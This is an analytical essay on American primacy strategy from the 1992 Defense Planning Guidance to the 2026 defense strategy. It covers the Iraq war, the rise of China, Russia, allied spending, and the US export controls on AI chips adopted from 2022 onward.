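The 1992 draft proposed to prevent the rise of a peer competitor mostly by slow, peaceful means, such as alliances and a military lead large enough to discourage rivals. Its targets were the strongest countries, or countries that might one day join them. War with one of them would be a disaster and a sign that the policy had failed.

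A preventive war is an attack on a state that is not about to strike but may become more dangerous later. Lawyers and strategists distinguish it from preemption, an attack on an enemy that is visibly preparing its own. The usual target of a preventive war is a weaker state, because a strong one could retaliate. A government can pursue either preventive war or global primacy without the other. Israel, which had no prospect of global primacy, made a preventive attack when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Clinton kept forces of unmatched strength and never invaded Iraq.

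Bush's strategy contained both, in different chapters. The fifth, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, argued that the United States could no longer rely solely on a "reactive posture" because rogue states and terrorists might be impossible to deter. PBS (2002) reported a passage justifying action against a serious threat "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. Bush called this preemption, but acting without knowing when or where an attack will come is preventive in the ordinary sense.

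The official case for war used the second idea. In an article, NORTHCOM, the American military command that defends North America, explained the new strategy by citing Iraq's alleged chemical and biological weapons, its pursuit of nuclear ones and its supposed ties to terrorists. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

### Did the 1992 work supply the rationale for Iraq?

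James Mann argued in *The True Rationale* (2004) that the reasons for the invasion of Iraq a year earlier went back to the strategy Cheney's Pentagon had developed in 1992. The title implies that the reasons the government gave were not the real ones.

There is a reasonable case for linking the 1992 guidance to the Iraq war. Shulsky, who had written the overview for the first draft in 1991, ran a Pentagon office that prepared material on Iraq before the war, and Khalilzad became Bush's envoy to the Iraqi opposition. The February draft predicted "ad hoc assemblies" in place of permanent coalitions, and Bush went to war with a "coalition of the willing", without explicit new authority from the Security Council. The draft also called for the United States to remain the main outside power in the Gulf and, as The Christian Science Monitor reported, to use force if necessary against the spread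 of nuclear weapons.

Mann's supporters can even derive the invasion from the first objective. They can argue that the Gulf was a critical region, so the United States had to prevent a hostile power from dominating it. A hostile government with nuclear weapons might frighten American forces away and then dominate the Gulf, so Washington should remove that government before it had the weapons.

But the last step follows only if deterrence and containment would fail. Clinton's officials accepted the earlier steps. Aspin warned in 1993 that a regional enemy with nuclear weapons would challenge the American ability to use force, and he wanted forces able to "seize, disable, or destroy" such arsenals. The administration nevertheless relied on sanctions, air patrols over Iraq and troops in Kuwait. Iraq's army in 2003 was much weaker than the one that invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody thought it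 could soon overrun the Gulf.

The published parts of the 1992 drafts do not propose overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Cheney and Wolfowitz had served in the administration that left him in power in 1991, partly because George H. W. Bush and his advisers feared having to occupy Iraq. The censored parts might propose overthrowing him, but that would contradict the published parts, in which planners prepared mainly to repel Iraqi aggression.

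The campaign to remove Saddam Hussein had other origins. Responsible Statecraft traces part of it to a 1996 memorandum that the former Pentagon official Richard Perle prepared with Douglas Feith and David Wurmser for Benjamin Netanyahu, the incoming Israeli prime minister. The three urged ousting Saddam as part of a plan to free Israel from pressure to give up land to the Palestinians. Feith later became the third-ranking official in the Pentagon, and Wurmser joined Cheney's staff. The Project for the New American Century called for Saddam's removal in a public letter to Clinton in January 1998. Later that year Congress passed, and Clinton signed, an act that made support for a change of government in Iraq official policy.

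The idea had wide support before 2001, for reasons that had little to do with peer competitors. But it did not lead to an invasion during Bush's first eight months, even though most of the men from 1992 were already in office. The attacks of 11 September changed that by persuading Bush that he could not accept risks that Clinton had tolerated.

Some people who shared the aims of 1992 also opposed the Iraq war. Scowcroft, whose staff had cleared the guidance with minor edits, argued publicly against an invasion in August 2002 because he thought it would distract from the fight against terrorism. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who believes that the United States should stop any other state from dominating its own region, opposed the war too. Their opposition suggests that preventing a rival did not require a war with Iraq.

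Mann is right that the Iraq war is hard to imagine without American primacy. The United States had no great-power enemy, forces designed to win alone and officials used to the idea of acting alone, so it could consider an invasion that other countries could not. Those conditions came partly from the 1992 strategy, but also from the Soviet collapse and from Clinton, who kept most of the forces. They explain Bush's ability to invade better than his reasons for doing so.

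## Whether rivals emerged: Europe, Japan, Russia and China since 1992

The February draft's first objective was to prevent a new rival on the Soviet scale, and in 2002 George W. Bush published a similar aim. Whether the strategy worked depends partly on what other countries would have done without it, which nobody can observe. But several writers wrote forecasts in the 1990s, and the reasons they gave are easier to check.

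### Forecasts from the 1990s

Krauthammer, who defended the leaked draft in 1992, had already named the period in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990). Most commentators expected the Soviet decline to leave several centres of power, chiefly Japan, Germany and a united Europe. Krauthammer replied that wealth does not automatically make a country powerful, and pointed out that Germany and Japan had done very little after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought equals of the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so". American primacy might last only a decade if the country ruined its own economy, but he blamed that danger on low savings, poor schools and borrowing rather than on defence, which took 5.4 percent of national output, a little over half its share under President Kennedy.

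Krauthammer was not always so confident. In a newspaper column cited by the journalist Fareed Zakaria, he predicted that Germany and Japan would very soon pursue foreign policies independent of Washington. This was a common view. Paul Tsongas, a Democratic presidential candidate, repeatedly told audiences in 1992 that the Cold War was over and that "Japan and Germany won".

The political scientist Christopher Layne expected in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010. He argued that because economies grow at different speeds, some countries will always be catching up with the leader. As they do, they acquire interests abroad and want military forces to protect them. They also have reason to fear even a friendly leader, because its government or intentions may change, so they copy the methods that made it strong.

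Layne tested this on two earlier periods in which he thought one state had no equal. The first was France's dominance in Europe in 1660. By 1713, England and Austria had reformed their armies and administrations on French lines and become great powers. The second was Britain's dominance in 1860. Over the next half-century, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.9 to 14.8 percent, slightly above Britain's. Two cases are a small sample, and neither France nor Britain led in everything at once, as the United States did in 1993.

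Layne thought the benefits Washington offered its allies would speed the rise of rivals. The leading power pays for its allies' defence, so they can invest the savings in industry, and open trade spreads its technology abroad. He wrote that Washington might use force to stop one rising challenger, but uneven growth would soon produce another.

William Wohlforth, then at Georgetown University, argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American primacy was stable. By this he meant that it would be both lasting and peaceful, a definition Nuno Monteiro discusses in *Unrest Assured*. A state that wants to balance a stronger one has to build its own forces or find allies, and Wohlforth thought the American lead had made both impractical. Allies pool their strength badly, since each would rather the others did the work and none wants to be the first to offend the leader. Past coalitions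 had formed against powers in the middle of a continent, such as Germany, while the United States is an ocean away from the countries that might oppose it. He expected peace because no other state could hope to win a contest for first place. He saw the main danger as the United States withdrawing from world affairs.

Layne and Wohlforth agreed about how strong the United States was but disagreed about whether other states react to strength itself or only to a threat. The political scientist Stephen Walt held that they react to threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as on size. On this view, Japan had more reason to worry about China than about the United States. Layne answered that a state with no equal is dangerous whatever it intends, because other states will have no one to turn to if they misjudge its intentions. American leaders believed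 that others trusted them. Three weeks before Vesser sent out the draft, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that the world regarded the one remaining superpower "with no dread".

For about ten years events supported Wohlforth's argument. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) noted in *American Primacy in Perspective* that over the previous decade Russia's decline had accelerated and Japan had stagnated. The historian Paul Kennedy had warned in 1987 that the United States might overstretch itself. According to *Preserving American Primacy*, a study released by the Pentagon, he wrote in February 2002 that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power".

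Layne conceded in 2006 that his forecast had been wrong. He wrote that realists like him had overlooked the attractions of siding with the United States, the internal problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan, and the fact that opposing an established leader is harder than stopping a rising state. But he kept the theory, which predicts that a balance will form but not when, so no delay can disprove it. He also kept changing the dates he did give. In *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), he had given American primacy "perhaps another decade". In 2006 he thought that China might be starting to prove him right.

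### The figures

The table uses current dollars at market exchange rates. The economic figures come from the World Bank and the military figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The numbers are rounded, and all the Chinese military figures and the 2024 Russian one are estimates.

| Country | Economy 1992 ($ trillion) | 2010 | 2024 | Military 1992 ($ billion) | 2010 | 2024 |
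|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.5 | 15.0 | 29.2 | 325 | 740 | 997 |
| China | 0.4 | 6.1 | 18.7 | 12 | 105 | 314 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 37 | 55 | 55 |
| Germany | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 40 | 43 | 88 |
| Russia | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | no reliable figure | 59 | 149 |

Exchange rates distort these comparisons. Japan's economy grew a little after 1992, but the weak yen reduced its dollar value in 2024. Russia's currency was collapsing in 1992, so a dollar figure for its military spending that year would mean little. Chinese soldiers and shipyards cost much less than American ones, and economists who adjust for this get a considerably higher figure for China's military spending, though they disagree about how much higher.

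### Europe and Japan

Western Europe met the draft's test for a critical region better than anywhere else. In 1992 the countries of today's European Union together had a somewhat larger economy than the United States, enough to support a superpower under a single government, but no government ever controlled it all. In December 1998 Britain and France proposed that the Union should have the capacity for "autonomous action", backed by its own forces. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, warned the Europeans not to separate their defence from NATO, duplicate its work or discriminate against its members outside the Union. Her concern was much the same as the 1992 draft's, though she expressed it more politely. European governments promised a force of about 60,000 troops by 2003 but never fielded it as planned.

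Layne calls this "leash-slipping". An ally that attempts it wants enough military strength to run its own foreign policy, but does not expect the United States to attack. The drafters were right that some allies would want this, but there is little sign that it would have produced a hostile superpower.

Japan worried Americans more in 1992. Layne had cited a forecast that its national output might equal or exceed America's early in the next decade. Michael May, replying in the journal, thought even this would make little difference to relations among the great powers. Japan never caught up, so his view was not tested. Its asset bubble had already burst, and by 2010 China's economy was larger than Japan's. The Virginia Quarterly Review attributes the extent of American predominance partly to an unexpected economic decline in Japan and Germany.

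Weakness does not explain everything, because the Japanese and German governments chose to stay militarily modest. Japan had the world's second-largest economy until about 2010 and spent roughly 1 percent of its output on its military. It could have doubled that without much strain. Germany cut its military spending from about 2 percent of output in the early 1990s to little more than 1 percent.

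The drafters would have said that American protection made it easy for Germany and Japan not to become great military powers. Another explanation is that voters in both countries wanted to stay out of great-power politics after 1945 and would have made the same choice without American troops. Events since 2022 give some evidence for the drafters' view. Japan's government decided in December 2022 to raise security spending to 2 percent of output by 2027. In March 2025 Germany amended its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limit on borrowing. Russia and China were the main reasons, but Friedrich Merz, who was about to become German chancellor, had also said that Europe must achieve independence from the United States. Both countries moved to spend more on their own defence when the danger grew and the American guarantee looked less certain, which suggests that the guarantee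 had kept their spending down.

This supports the draft's offer of security but not its threat. Washington never had to discourage Germany or Japan from seeking a larger role, because neither sought one. Both are now arming alongside the United States, with its encouragement, and Germany has not become the nuclear-armed power Krauthammer described.

### Russia

The planners of 1992 were right about Russia in one respect, as Vladimir Putin roughly followed the path they had predicted. He tightened his control of Russian politics after becoming president in 2000 and then rebuilt the armed forces. Russia fought Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

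This was the long warning during which the United States was supposed to rebuild its forces, a plan called reconstitution. The plan's weak point was the delay between warning and response. The Pentagon withdrew its last tanks from Germany in the spring of 2013, five years after the war in Georgia and less than a year before Russia took Crimea. American officials had seen the evidence, but many had considered the Georgian war a local quarrel, and they had wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to pay for.

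Russia has not regained the Soviet Union's rank. In 2024 its economy was about one-thirteenth the size of the American economy, and in 2022 its army failed to capture Kyiv even though Russia borders Ukraine. Its nuclear arsenal is comparable to the American one, so it is a peer in that respect. In the draft's terms, Russia is a hostile power that has attacked its neighbours but has not gained control of a critical region.

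It is harder to say whether American policy helped make Russia hostile. The Defense Planning Guidance favoured a democratic partnership with Russia and also considered security commitments in eastern Europe. Clinton and his successors made those commitments by bringing Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and later the Baltic states into NATO. Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that expanding the alliance towards Ukraine had provoked Putin. Poles and Estonians reply, correctly, that Russia has attacked only neighbours outside NATO, which is an argument for the alliance's guarantee. Putin has also described Ukraine as historically part of Russia, and a promise to keep it out of NATO would not have settled that claim.

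### China against the draft's test

In 1992 the American economy was about fifteen times the size of China's at market exchange rates. By 2010 it was about two and a half times the size, and by 2024 only about one and a half times. After adjusting for China's lower prices, international agencies rank its economy as the larger of the two from the mid-2010s. China's military spending rose from about one twenty-fifth of the American figure to almost a third. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024.

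China's economy reached about three quarters the size of the American economy in 2021, but its relative size fell to under two thirds by 2024 because of a housing slump, a weaker currency and higher American inflation. Extending the trend since 1992 in a straight line would therefore be a poor way to predict the next twenty years.

By most estimates, China's economy is larger relative to the American economy than the Soviet economy ever was. But the Soviet Union roughly matched American military spending for years, had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and controlled half of Europe. China has one formal ally, North Korea, and one acknowledged overseas naval base, in Djibouti, and it does not control Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

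Brooks and Wohlforth therefore place China in a class by itself, above every other state but below a superpower. They made this case in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the 21st Century* (2016), where they also dropped the word "unipolarity" because it was too imprecise to measure gradual change. A contributor to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, gives one reason for ranking China below a superpower. Past challengers such as imperial Germany had about as many people as the leading state, so by the time their output was similar, they were about as rich per person and as technically advanced. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it can match American output when each Chinese citizen produces a quarter as much. A poorer country has less to spare for its military after it has fed and housed everyone, and it may find the most advanced weapons harder to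 make.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth still held that the world had one superpower and that serious balancing against it was largely absent. Critics reply that a country with no rival would not spend nearly $1 trillion a year on its military and still worry about losing a war near Taiwan. They have a point about the Western Pacific, where China would be fighting close to home and the United States would have to cross an ocean. Elsewhere, Brooks and Wohlforth's description still seems right.

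The draft's theory fared worse than its forecast, because China became a near-peer without conquering any region.

### Trade and engagement

The February draft had offered the advanced industrial nations a stake in the existing order. Clinton and the younger Bush later extended much the same offer to China, a policy that became known as engagement. Layne describes two schools of thought, one that wanted to contain China and one, associated with the Clinton administration, that hoped to make it behave responsibly by tying it into the world economy and international institutions.

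In 1994 Clinton stopped making China's trading status depend on its human rights record. Congress still had to reconsider that status every year, and a vote against China would have raised many American tariffs about ninefold. In 2000 Congress made the status permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American tariffs hardly changed, but companies could now build factories in China without the risk that an annual vote would raise them. American goods imports from China rose from $100 billion in 2000 to $365 billion in 2010 and about $539 billion in 2018.

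Officials pursued the policy because they wanted markets for American companies, cheap goods for consumers, and China's help with North Korea and, after 2001, with terrorism. Many also said that trade would make China freer. George W. Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy welcomed China's prosperity but not a military build-up, a position that made sense only if a prosperous China would choose not to arm.

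In the early 1990s Deng Xiaoping advised China's leaders to hide their capabilities and bide their time. In 2002 Jiang Zemin called the next twenty years a "period of strategic opportunity". Layne described this approach in 2006 as "economic prebalancing", meaning a state closes the economic and technological gap first and delays an arms build-up that might provoke opposition early. Reconstitution depended on noticing a rival's military preparations, so the approach was a good way to avoid triggering it, whether or not Deng had the Pentagon in mind.

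### Mearsheimer and his critics

The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks engagement with China was a disastrous mistake, and in 2021 he suggested it may have been the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history. He argues that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so each tries to dominate its own region, as the United States dominates the Americas, and to stop any other state from doing the same. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he expected China to become a potential peer competitor if it kept growing fast, whatever its form of government. On this view, Washington should have slowed China's growth while China was still weak.

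In 2008 the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued instead that the order the United States had built was "hard to overturn and easy to join", so China could get rich within it and would have little to gain by attacking it. China has not tried to wreck the trading system that made it rich, and it is one of the largest contributors to the United Nations budget. But it has also built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims there in 2016, and put increasing military pressure on Taiwan. Mearsheimer's forecast of these disputes has held up better than the hope that trade would prevent them.

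Charles Glaser, another realist, accepted much of Mearsheimer's starting point but reached a milder conclusion. He argues that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make the United States and China hard to conquer, so each can be fairly secure without dominating the other's neighbourhood. He sees Taiwan as the exception because both governments care about it and neither can easily give way. Alastair Iain Johnston, who studies Chinese foreign policy, disputes that engagement failed. He argues that its architects mostly had narrower aims than turning China into a democracy, such as bringing it into arms control agreements, and often achieved them.

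The sharpest challenge to Mearsheimer's remedy comes from Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, which argues that American primacy can last in a nuclear world, depending on Washington's own strategy. A rising state with nuclear weapons need not fear for its survival, so it has little reason to pay for an arms race if the leading power lets its economy grow. If the leading power tries to hold the rising state's economy back, the rising state must arm to protect its growth. On this reasoning, containment in the 1990s would have produced a poorer and angrier China sooner. *Less is More*, in The National Interest, makes a similar point about primacy in general, that trying to prolong it brings challengers sooner.

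Both sides are speculating about how China would have behaved in different circumstances. Mearsheimer is right that China's wealth paid for its ships and missiles. But China also grew quickly in the 1980s, when it sided with Washington against Moscow, so growth alone does not determine how a government treats the United States.

### What American policy could have changed

China's growth began with its own reforms and came from sources the United States did not control. From 1978 its leaders let farmers sell their crops for profit, allowed private firms and invited foreign investment. The economy grew about 14 percent in 1992, nine years before China joined the World Trade Organization. Chinese households and firms saved an unusually large share of their income, hundreds of millions of people could move from farms to factories, and Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong supplied much of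 the early investment.

The United States controlled access to its own market. In 2010 American purchases of Chinese goods were worth about 6 percent of China's output. Much of that value came from parts that Chinese factories had imported, so the direct contribution to output was smaller. Exporting also taught Chinese firms to meet foreign standards, a benefit that is harder to measure.

Suppose a hostile American trade policy had cut Chinese growth by two percentage points a year from 2001 to 2010, from about 10.5 percent to 8.5 percent. That is probably more than Washington could have achieved alone. China's economy would have been about 17 percent smaller in 2010, since (1.085/1.105) to the tenth power is 0.83. Growing at 8.5 percent a year, China would have made up the loss in a little over two years. To prevent China from ever becoming an economic equal, the United States would have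 had to keep Chinese output per head below a quarter of the American level indefinitely. It would have needed help from Europe and Japan, whose companies would have been glad to take the business.

Policy mattered more where the technology was military or scarce. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the United States and Europe stopped selling China weapons, and in 2005 Washington persuaded European governments not to lift their embargo. But China turned to Russia, whose leakage of advanced military technology the 1992 draft had listed among its concerns. China received its first Russian Su-27 fighters in 1992 and later bought destroyers and submarines. A hull from Ukraine became its first aircraft carrier. The Pentagon had identified the danger but had little influence over a bankrupt Russian arms industry. The controls on advanced chips that Joe Biden's administration imposed in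 2022 were also meant to keep militarily useful technology from China.

American policy may also have affected when China decided to arm. After Clinton sent two carrier groups to the waters near Taiwan in 1996, Beijing spent more on missiles, submarines and other weapons for keeping American ships at a distance. China would probably have built such weapons eventually, since it claims Taiwan, but the show of force made the work more urgent. The draft had expected superior strength to discourage competitors, whereas here it seems to have spurred China to arm faster.

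### The costs of primacy, and the case for it

The cost of primacy has to be measured against a cheaper strategy. The United States spent about 3.4 percent of its output on its military in 2024, by SIPRI's count. Barry Posen, a political scientist who favours a more restrained strategy, has proposed forces costing about 2.5 percent. The difference in 2024 was roughly $260 billion. The 3.4 percent spent in 2024 was still a smaller share of output than the 5.4 percent Krauthammer quoted in 1990.

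America's wars after the Cold War cost more than one would expect from its standing forces. *Unrest Assured* counts thirteen years of war in the first twenty-two years of that period. The opponents were all weaker, which fits Krauthammer's 1990 warning that small states with terrible weapons would be the main danger. So many years of war do not fit the claim that primacy is peaceful, unless "peaceful" refers only to relations among the strongest states.

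The Iraq war was the most expensive mistake. About 4,500 American service members died there, and Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of deaths, has documented roughly 200,000 Iraqi civilians killed by violence since 2003. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated federal spending on Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, excluding the future care of veterans. Primacy is partly responsible for these deaths and this spending, because forces that no one could oppose made the invasion possible.

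The war also diverted American attention from Asia. The Pentagon's review of September 2001 had warned that a military competitor might emerge there. American commanders then spent most of a decade fighting insurgents, and Barack Obama announced a shift towards Asia only in 2011. China's military spending had grown severalfold by then. The United States could not have stopped that growth, but it could have spent the decade building longer-range weapons, submarines and bases in the Pacific. *Preserving American Primacy* places the peak of perceived American power between the rout of the Taliban and the collapse of organised resistance in Iraq, a period of less than two years.

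Brands defends the strategy by comparing what followed with what officials feared in the early 1990s: a nationalist Germany, a rearmed Japan, the spread of nuclear weapons and a return to the rivalries that had produced two world wars. For a quarter of a century, most of this did not happen. Few great powers have gone so long without a serious enemy, and many other countries grew richer and more democratic during that time. He thinks officials in 1992 chose sensibly among the options they had.

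Brooks, Wohlforth and Ikenberry made a related case in 2013, arguing that American alliances restrain allies as well as enemies, that security guarantees give Washington bargaining power on trade, and that there is little evidence that military spending at this level harms the economy. They considered the Iraq War a blunder that the strategy neither required nor made likely. They also argued that Layne's "offshore balancing", which would bring American troops home and leave local powers to contain one another, would save less than it promised, because the United States would have to fight its way back in if the local powers failed.

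The defence of the strategy is strongest for Europe and Japan, where the alliances cost little beyond the forces and probably prevented a good deal of arming. It is less convincing on Iraq, because for years the strategy gave every president the option of invading, and one of them was likely to take it. On China, the defence is only that primacy lasted a long time. That is true, but the Defense Planning Guidance aimed to prevent any peer competitor from emerging.

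Layne (2018) went further, saying that the whole post-war American order was in danger because the centre of the world's economy was moving away from Europe and North America. By then, American officials had begun to say something similar.

### The official reassessment, 2017 to 2026

Donald Trump's first National Security Strategy, published in December 2017, described China and Russia as challengers to American power. It rejected the idea behind engagement, that bringing rivals into international institutions and trade would make them trustworthy partners: "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." It also accused the United States of "strategic complacency" since the 1990s for taking its military superiority for granted. That charge fits later policymakers better than the 1992 Defense Planning Guidance, which took almost nothing for granted.

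In January 2018 James Mattis, Trump's defense secretary, published a summary of a new National Defense Strategy, in which he wrote that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the Pentagon's main concern. American forces had once been able to operate almost anywhere without serious opposition, he wrote, but now every domain was contested. He said China wanted to dominate its region in the near term and later displace the United States as the leading world power. Mattis was acknowledging that a potential peer had emerged. He also moved away from Aspin's standard of fighting two regional wars, calling instead for forces that could defeat one major power while deterring opportunists elsewhere.

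Mattis set the goal of "favorable regional balances of power", which sounds more modest than preventing a rival. The regions were the Indo-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and the Western Hemisphere, a list similar to the one in Cheney's Regional Defense Strategy. Biden kept most of this approach. In his 2022 strategy he called China the only competitor with both the intention and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order.

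Trump's second-term National Security Strategy, released in December 2025, blames American foreign policy elites for convincing themselves after the Cold War that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was in the country's interest. It says they overestimated what Americans would pay for and let allies pass the cost of their defence to the United States. It also rejects three decades of policy towards China. Opening American markets was supposed to draw China into a rules-based order, but the strategy says China "got rich and powerful" and used its wealth to its own advantage.

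The 2025 National Security Strategy rejects global domination for the United States, but in the same sentence commits it to preventing global, and in some cases regional, domination by others. That is close to the narrow reading of the 1992 objective, which was to keep hostile powers from controlling critical regions. The strategy calls for the world's most powerful and technologically advanced military and for deterring a war over Taiwan, ideally by "preserving military overmatch". It abandons the belief that Washington should run the whole international system but still holds that no other country may. It now ranks the Western Hemisphere first among the regions and claims a right to keep outside powers from controlling important assets there.

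Elbridge Colby, who had helped to lead the 2018 strategy, held Wolfowitz's 1992 job of under secretary for policy when the Pentagon published its National Defense Strategy in January 2026. The strategy ranks China as the second most powerful country in the world, and the strongest relative to the United States since the nineteenth century. If that is right, the first objective of 1992 has failed. The strategy's stated goal is to stop China from dominating the United States or its allies, "not to dominate" China. It aims to do this through a balance of power in the Indo-Pacific and forces strong enough to defeat an attack along the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

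In January 1993 Cheney rejected a world in which several military powers balanced one another, and he feared that allies would return to separate national defences. The 2026 strategy asks European allies to take the main responsibility for their own conventional defence, with limited American support, and describes Russia as a threat they can manage. It asks South Korea to do the same against North Korea.

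## Chip export controls and the American aim of staying ahead in AI, 2022 to 2026

When Mattis acknowledged in 2018 that China was becoming a potential peer, he was thinking mainly of armed forces. The Biden administration later focused on keeping a lead in a narrower field, computer chips and the artificial intelligence that runs on them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the change on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said American export controls had followed a "sliding scale", which required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do the calculating,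 and memory chips.

In 1991 Shulsky had wanted American weapons to stay one generation ahead, so the old sliding scale for chips was already more demanding. On a sliding scale, the government can let China buy an older chip each time American companies bring out a better one, which keeps the ratio between the two about the same, while a fixed limit makes the ratio grow. Suppose the best American chips double in performance every two years and China starts with chips a quarter as good. After six years, China's chips are still a quarter as good on a sliding scale, but only one thirty-second as good under a fixed limit. A fixed limit works only if China cannot make better chips itself, so Washington also had to control the machines that make them.

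Sullivan also drew confidence from the measures against Russia. The United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology after it invaded Ukraine earlier in 2022, and he said it was putting chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent sales but also harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

### What the October 2022 rules blocked

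Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods, issued rules that put the speech into effect. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described them as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed.

The bureau restricted the sale of finished AI chips to China. Its limit combined a chip's calculating speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave chips idle. The limit covered the A100 and H100, the best AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections that kept them just within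 the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became famous in January 2025 when it nearly matched the best American models, had trained on about 2,000 H800s. The bureau dropped the connection test in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of A800s and H800s.

The rules on chip factories were stricter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a Chinese-owned factory would face a "presumption of denial" when it applied for American equipment if it made any of the following:

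- logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre class or smaller, with the three-dimensional transistors that such chips use;
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuits sit together, of 18 nanometres or less;
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more.

The bureau decided licence applications for multinational companies' factories in China case by case. It also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory, which affected engineers who already worked in one. Finally, it claimed authority over some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this rule, a Chinese company could have designed its own AI chip and had it made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

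Officials gave military reasons for the limits, saying that China used these chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, described his job as keeping sensitive technology from China's military and intelligence services, a narrower aim than Sullivan's. A government concerned only with the Chinese army could in principle have targeted the army's suppliers, but the limits covered every buyer in China. Officials could reply, probably correctly, that they cannot check where a chip goes after it arrives.

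### Why chips, and how allies came in

Building advanced AI takes data, good methods, skilled people and compute, the computing power used to train and run the models. Methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and data is easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop, and very few companies can make them. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and campaigns about the dangers of AI, only ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory. China cannot make enough of it, and the United States has barred its sale to China since December 2024.

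Washington could not control this supply chain alone. The bureau's announcement says only that it had "briefed and consulted" allies, which suggests they had not agreed to copy the rules. The Dutch government had blocked ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, but Dutch and Japanese companies still sold China many slightly older ones. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict those too, and both introduced their own rules later that year.

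This sequence resembles the argument for leadership that Cheney published in 1993, in which a country strong enough to act alone persuades others to join it. If the allies had refused, their companies would have gained Chinese customers at the expense of American ones, but Washington might have extended its rules to foreign machines that contain American parts.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration went further and published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, China could buy none, and most other countries faced a cap. The capped countries included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, all friendly to the United States. Officials worried that chips would pass through these countries to China, but the capped governments complained about how the United States had classified them, much as Germany and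 India had in 1992. Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

### The aim in official words

Trump stated the goal more bluntly than Sullivan had, and in stronger language than the Pentagon had removed from its draft Defense Planning Guidance in 1992. Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opened with his statement that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

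The plan called for denying adversaries advanced compute, and recommended that officials look into ways for a chip to confirm its own location, so that they could tell when someone had moved it to China. It also called for selling friendly countries a complete American package of chips, models and software, on the reasoning that countries that did not build on American technology would build on China's.

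On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Researchers usually use the term for a machine cleverer than all humans, but the order did not mean that anyone had built one. Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He had 120 days to produce a report, so it was due in early February 2027.

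Trump's choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI largely as a contest with China. But the group would also consult consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### Chip sales and talks with China

Some of Trump's decisions are hard to reconcile with these statements. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. In July it lifted the block. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case.

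The H200 has more than three times the processing performance limit that the bureau set in October 2022, but it is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips at the time of the decision. Selling it therefore brings back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, although no official described the decision that way. The White House argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in late 2026 that Washington still allowed H200 sales under licence.

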